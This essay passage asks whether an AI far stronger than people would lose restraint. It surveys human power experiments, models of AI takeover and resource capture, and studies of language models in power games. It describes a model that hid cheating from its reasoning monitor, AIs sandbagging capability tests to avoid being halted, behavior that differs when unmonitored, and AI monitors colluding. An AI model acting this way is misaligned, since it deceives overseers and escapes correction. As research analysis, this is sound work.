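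Researchers could answer the more basic question, whether people restrain themselves only out of fear, by looking at the participants with neither high nor low power. People like Ann would lie when nobody can check but not when they might lose their earnings, while people like Ben wouldn't lie in either case. Each person would ideally play only one version, so the researchers could estimate how common each type is but not tell which type a particular person is.

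Nobody seems to have run this whole experiment, and the closest ones have conflicting results. Kim and Guinote had 178 working adults recall having or lacking power, then offered them a small bonus for each puzzle they said they had solved. Only three of the six puzzles had a solution, so anyone who claimed more than three was lying. Recalling power made people feel far more in control but had no detectable effect on how much they lied (p = .396). The fear account predicts this result if the participants thought they couldn't be caught, but we would also expect it if recalling power doesn't affect cheating.

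The Swiss leaders became more selfish with more power, although their followers could never punish them, which suggests that power does something besides reducing fear. The Dutch students who rolled dice in private cubicles also became more selfish after recalling power, but only about 30 of them rolled. If 30% of people lie without power and 40% lie with it, an experiment needs about 350 people in each group, nearly twice Kim and Guinote's entire sample, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

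## Would an AI far stronger than people lack restraint?

Nearly everybody has someone to fear. Even a dictator can lose a war or be betrayed by a bodyguard. A superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people at practically everything, might have no one to fear. If it could get its own electricity, chips and repairs, and ran on computers that nobody could switch off, people would have no way to punish it. If it had behaved well only to avoid being shut down or retrained, it would then have no reason to continue.

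This argument doesn't depend on the approach-inhibition theory, and it's hard to fault given its assumptions. But its conclusion depends mostly on the last "if". An AI that held back because of its values would have the same reason to do so after it became far stronger than people.

### The argument for concern

*Human Indignity* (2018) contains an early version of this argument, about organizations that an AI runs with no person in control. A government can deter a criminal business by threatening to jail its owner, and the owner's friends and relatives can apply pressure too. Neither works if there is no owner. Unless somebody programmed sympathy into it, such an organization would also have no objection to harming people.

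*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes a similar point about national defense. Deterrence works only on an opponent that notices threats, weighs the consequences and changes its behavior. Sanctions, lawsuits and even military force may have little effect on an AI that can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy.

The most exact version comes from Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if

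x < (1 − θ) + γ

Here x is the share of resources people need for this. θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, so 1 − θ is the fraction it would lose without people. γ is the damage people could do to the AI in a conflict, also as a fraction of its full output.

Suppose people need 10% of the resources, and the AI no longer needs their help. If it produces $10 trillion a year and people could do $2 trillion worth of damage, γ is 20%, which is enough to protect them. If the AI's output grows to $100 trillion while people can still do only $2 trillion worth of damage, γ falls to 2%, which is too little to protect them.

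After that, only the AI's concern for people can protect them. Mohseni gives this concern a weight between 0 and 1, and shows that it must be at least

κx / (κx + b)

where κ is how much the AI could achieve with all the resources, and b is how well off people were before AI, which the model sets at about 0.63. If people need 10% of the resources, the minimum is 0.61 when κ is 10, but 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units, but the trend doesn't. The more an AI could do with people's land and energy, the more it has to care about people to leave these alone.

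That conclusion assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable and that people's needs don't shrink as fast as the AI's abilities grow. If AI makes people's own resources more productive at the same pace, x keeps falling, and the minimum levels off below 1. Mohseni accepts this but thinks there is a limit, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI alignment, looks at the choice from the AI's side. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and disappear with $10 million. What she does depends on how much she wants the money, how satisfied she is with her job, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. (Carlsmith calls the dislike of lying and stealing "inhibition", which is an objection to the act and has nothing to do with Gray's inhibition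 system.)

Some invented numbers illustrate how these interact. Suppose the money is worth 100 to her, keeping her job is worth 20, her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 30 from the value of a successful theft, and getting caught is worth −200. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth half of 70 minus half of 200, or −65, so she doesn't steal. With a 99% chance, it's worth about 67, so she does. If her dislike of lying and stealing subtracted 90 instead of 30, the theft would be worth only about 8 even at 99%. That's less than the 20 she gets from keeping her job, so she would stay honest even with almost nothing to fear.

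But suppose she is so clever that she can think of a hundred ways to get the money, and one involves hardly any lying. Her objection to that method may be only 30, so she would steal after all. Carlsmith argues that the same could happen with an AI that can take over the world easily and in many different ways. It wouldn't need to worry about failing, and it could probably find a method that doesn't violate its values. An AI that refuses to deceive anyone, for example, might still buy up all the farmland. So values may also fail to restrain a very powerful AI, at least if they rule out only particular methods.

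### Why its good behavior might depend on threat

None of this shows that an AI's restraint would depend on threat. One reason to expect that it would is if the AI had motives like ours. The research on people would then apply to it, but that research doesn't predict an AI without restraint. On average, power is only weakly linked to harmful behavior, and many people pass up money they could safely take.

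There is also good reason to doubt that an AI would have such motives. The approach and inhibition systems evolved in animals that had to find food and avoid predators. Human ancestors who took more food and mates when nobody could stop them may have left more descendants. If so, people may be born ready to exploit power when they get it. A language model learns by predicting text and has no such ancestors, so it may have no suppressed impulse for power to release.

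A language model might still have learned how powerful people behave. Human writing is full of tyrants and corrupt officials, and a model placed in a similar role might continue the pattern without anything like greed. But human writing also contains many decent parents, judges and nurses. Even Steven Byrnes, who is very pessimistic about superintelligence, accepts in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that imitating people doesn't make an AI ruthless by default, because most people aren't ruthless.

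The argument from training by penalties is stronger, and it doesn't depend on human psychology. Developers train models partly by rewarding some behavior and penalizing other behavior. Suppose they penalize a model every time they catch it lying. A model that never lies and one that lies only when nobody can catch it would both get a perfect score, so the training may produce either. Byrnes describes "it's bad to lie" turning into "it's bad to get caught lying". If the model has learned the second rule, it will be honest only while it expects its lies to be caught.

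Still, penalties don't have to produce this result. A penalty in training directly changes the numbers inside the model, whether or not the model predicts the penalty, and training may produce a model that simply doesn't lie.

Byrnes expects the worse result because he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. To reach superintelligence, he argues, developers will have to build AIs that search for whatever achieves a goal, and such AIs will lie if lying works. A commenter on the essay objected that people also pursue goals and invent things, yet their social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless, and a model that starts by imitating people might keep something similar. Byrnes replied that what an AI learned by imitation will matter less and less as it learns more for itself. Neither side can point to an example, because nobody has built such a system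 yet.

### Reasons it might hold back anyway

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even an AI that cares nothing for people and fears no punishment may stop short of ruining them. Economists have long studied rulers and bandits who were much stronger than their victims but often did better by not taking everything. If several AIs compete and people can move between them, a greedy AI will lose its people to a rival. If one AI has trapped everybody, it still gains from what they will produce next year. People can also refuse to produce more than they need to survive, and because an AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet, it may have to pay in advance if it wants more.

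Suppose the trapped population produces goods worth 100 a year but can't produce anything more if the AI takes everything. Taking everything gets the AI 100, once. If it instead takes 30 every year and values each year's goods at 90% of the previous year's, the total is worth 300 to it, so a patient AI leaves people most of what they make. If it values each year's goods at only half of the previous year's, the total is worth 60, and it takes everything now.

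This would be restraint without a threat of punishment or an objection to harming people, much as a farmer takes care of a dairy cow. Like the farmer's restraint, it would last only while people produce something that the AI can't get more efficiently by using their land and energy itself. Mohseni gives the example of the United States, which lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles had replaced them.

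No one hated the horses, but no one feared them either, and some people find that part of the comparison reassuring. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Matthew Barnett, 2024) and the discussion below it argue that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier for AIs but also less important. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today, so few people have a reason to attack them. More people would have a reason if hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments. The experiments on threatened leaders fit this argument, since leaders who loved authority sabotaged talented subordinates only when they could lose their position.

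But the Swiss business students who took their followers' money weren't defending themselves against anyone, and an AI with nothing to fear from people may likewise want what they have. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that people lose nothing if the AI can get what it wants without touching anything of theirs. An AI could make people worse off without starting a war, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

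Barnett discusses a version of this problem, which is that people often destroy wild animals' habitats without meaning the animals any harm. He thinks people would fare better than wild animals do because people can negotiate, make agreements and perhaps enhance their own abilities. He also suggests that AIs might develop a norm against harming weaker agents, since each generation of AIs will one day be weaker than its successors. Such a norm would be a kind of threat-based restraint, with the threat coming from future AIs instead of people.

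In the same discussion, Barnett thinks people mostly avoid cheating because societies have arranged things so that cheating fails, citing students who began cheating with ChatGPT once that worked. A commenter replies that most people never consider stealing, because they have an inborn wish to do what the people they respect would approve of. If Barnett is right, restraint lasts as long as cheating fails, and an AI far stronger than people could cheat them successfully. The commenter's explanation would make people's good behavior more reliable, but that reliability wouldn't extend to an AI without the inborn wish.

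An AI that people can't threaten might still face threats from other AIs. Mohseni models a population in which some AIs leave people a share of resources and others keep everything. The selfish ones have more to grow with, so they spread unless somebody penalizes them. Suppose the generous AIs leave people 10%. If monitors catch 40% of the selfish AIs and take half of what they have, a selfish AI loses 20% on average and ends up with less than a generous one.

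That works well if people or independent systems do the monitoring. But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, and selfish monitors don't report anyone, detection gets worse as selfishness spreads. Once half the AIs are selfish, the expected loss has fallen to 10%, and beyond that point the selfish ones take over. So at least some of the AIs have to be willing to protect people for reasons other than fear.

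### Correcting an AI before it gets that strong

The premise that people can't threaten the AI doesn't hold yet, though it may at a later stage. Developers can still retrain, restrict or switch off today's models, and they could use this time to give an AI values that don't depend on threat.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* makes this task look easier than Mohseni's figure of 0.99 suggests. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong goals could do terrible damage if it pursued them with enormous power. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power or resist correction, just as an honest person doesn't calculate what the money could do before refusing to steal. Such an AI wouldn't need to want exactly what people want. Its reasons for refusing could even be quite strange, as long as it refused in every situation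 it actually met.

Mohseni's minimum applies to an AI that trades people's welfare against its other goals, so it doesn't apply to an AI like this. Refusal has its own weakness, which the clever employee illustrates. Carlsmith admits that an AI might find a route to power that its rules don't forbid. He thinks that relying on strange AIs smarter than people to turn down power might work but is extremely dangerous.

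It may also be hard to tell whether the correction has worked. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, another essay in Carlsmith's series, says that an AI's motives have to prevent misbehavior even where misbehavior could succeed. Developers can't safely test how an AI would treat people it could overpower by giving it a real chance to overpower them. They can stage a realistic imitation, but an AI that recognizes the imitation can tell that misbehavior would fail.

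Mohseni adds that if people would halt any AI that turned out to be too capable, a capable AI has a reason to do badly on tests of its abilities. Even a well-meaning AI has this reason if it values being allowed to continue. Hiding its abilities wouldn't prove bad intentions, but it could cause people to miss the moment when they should have stopped it.

### How AI models use power now

No experiment has tested an AI more powerful than people. Every model in the studies below ran on computers that people controlled, and most played games with imaginary money. The studies can show whether current models behave differently when they gain power inside a game or expect somebody to check what they do, but not what a model would do if nobody could stop it.

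The dictator game is the closest test of what a model does when it has nothing to fear from the other player. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had eight models play it 100 times each. Four were ordinary models and four were versions that reason at length before answering.

| Developer | Share given away, ordinary model | Share given away, reasoning version |
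|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 42% |
| Google | 47% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 49% | 28% |
| Anthropic | 41% | 32% |

People give away about 28% on average, so even the least generous model roughly matched them. But a model may lose nothing by giving away imaginary money, and these models had probably read about the game. The drop within each pair is more informative. Longer reasoning made the models less generous in all four cases, which fits Byrnes's worry that reasoning about what is advantageous will override what a model learned by imitating people. These are older models, though, and reasoning doesn't always have a large effect. One of Anthropic's models cooperated in 96 of 100 rounds of another game, the prisoner's dilemma, even when it reasoned at length.

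In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds and gave one copy more power than the rest. Whatever they left in the pool doubled after each round, up to a maximum of $120, so together they could take half of it each round without shrinking it. If less than $12 remained, the pool collapsed and the game ended.

In the basic game, all four players chose at the same time and could take up to $30 each. A "boss" had the same limit but chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "king" also chose last and could take everything that was left. In a final version, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. Borah ran each version five times per model, and the table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

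| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Power clearly made a difference, but greed is only part of the explanation. When GPT-4o-mini was king, it took 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed in the first round. The four players earned about $42 in total, compared with about $258 each when they were equals. The king made itself much poorer, which looks more like bad planning than uninhibited selfishness.

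GPT-4o and o3 did better as kings. In their successful games, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one, when it had no future income to protect. Thompson's patient ruler would behave the same way, and the pattern suggests that at least some of the restraint was self-interest.

The models might also have associated the word "king" with greedy kings in stories, though Borah found that neutral names for the roles made little difference in the two models tested. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of threat, because players couldn't fine or remove each other even in the basic game, which had no king.

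Two other papers suggest that the effect of power depends on which model has it. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) put two OpenAI models in charge of others under identical conditions. The larger one, GPT-6 Sol, generally began exploiting others more often than the smaller GPT-6 Luna, and the two made the same choice about 66% of the time. A model's willingness to take the lead was a poor predictor of how it would treat others once in charge. A comparison of two models can't establish that more capable models are generally more exploitative.

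*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models were less swayed than people by arbitrary differences in status. However, telling a more capable model that it was senior made it defer less to its partner, even when the partner might have had useful information. This resembles a confident boss who has stopped listening, but it needn't involve anything like a feeling of power, because a model might reasonably treat "you are senior" as evidence that its own judgment is better.

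### What penalties teach

Evidence about penalties is more relevant to the argument for concern. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalized one such model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on its tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025). The model stated such intentions less often, but it kept cheating and concealed this in its reasoning.

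The penalty had partly taught the model not to mention cheating, much as the lesson "it's bad to lie" could become "it's bad to get caught lying". Training was especially prone to go wrong in this way because the penalty depended on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The result doesn't show that every penalty has the same effect.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tested whether models would give something up to avoid running over animals in a game. Normally the researchers didn't tell the models that they were counting the animals. When they said only that the game was an evaluation, Anthropic's Sonnet model killed 10% of the animals, down from 19%, while its Haiku model didn't change significantly. When they said that the treatment of animals would affect the score, both models killed fewer than 1%.

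The models may have been kinder for reasons other than the score, because telling a model that something affects the score also indicates that somebody cares about it. If Dana tells Omar that she always checks the footnotes, he may take more trouble over them because he fears her criticism or because he hadn't realized that they mattered. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a model that its users care about the animals but that the animals won't affect the score.

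Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Natural Schemers* that ordinary rewards for following rules could widen the gap between a model's monitored and unmonitored behavior, but mainly in models they had first given certain goals and beliefs. Training by penalties and rewards can therefore produce restraint that depends on being watched, but whether it does seems to depend a good deal on what the model is like beforehand.

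Carlsmith is more hopeful about training in general. He thinks fairly basic methods have taught current models to behave well, and that this behavior carries over reasonably well, though not perfectly, to situations somewhat unlike their training. He adds that anyone who treats a model's bad behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behavior there as evidence too.

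Once an AI had outgrown human control, though, nobody could correct its mistakes, and that is the one difference from all its training that matters here.
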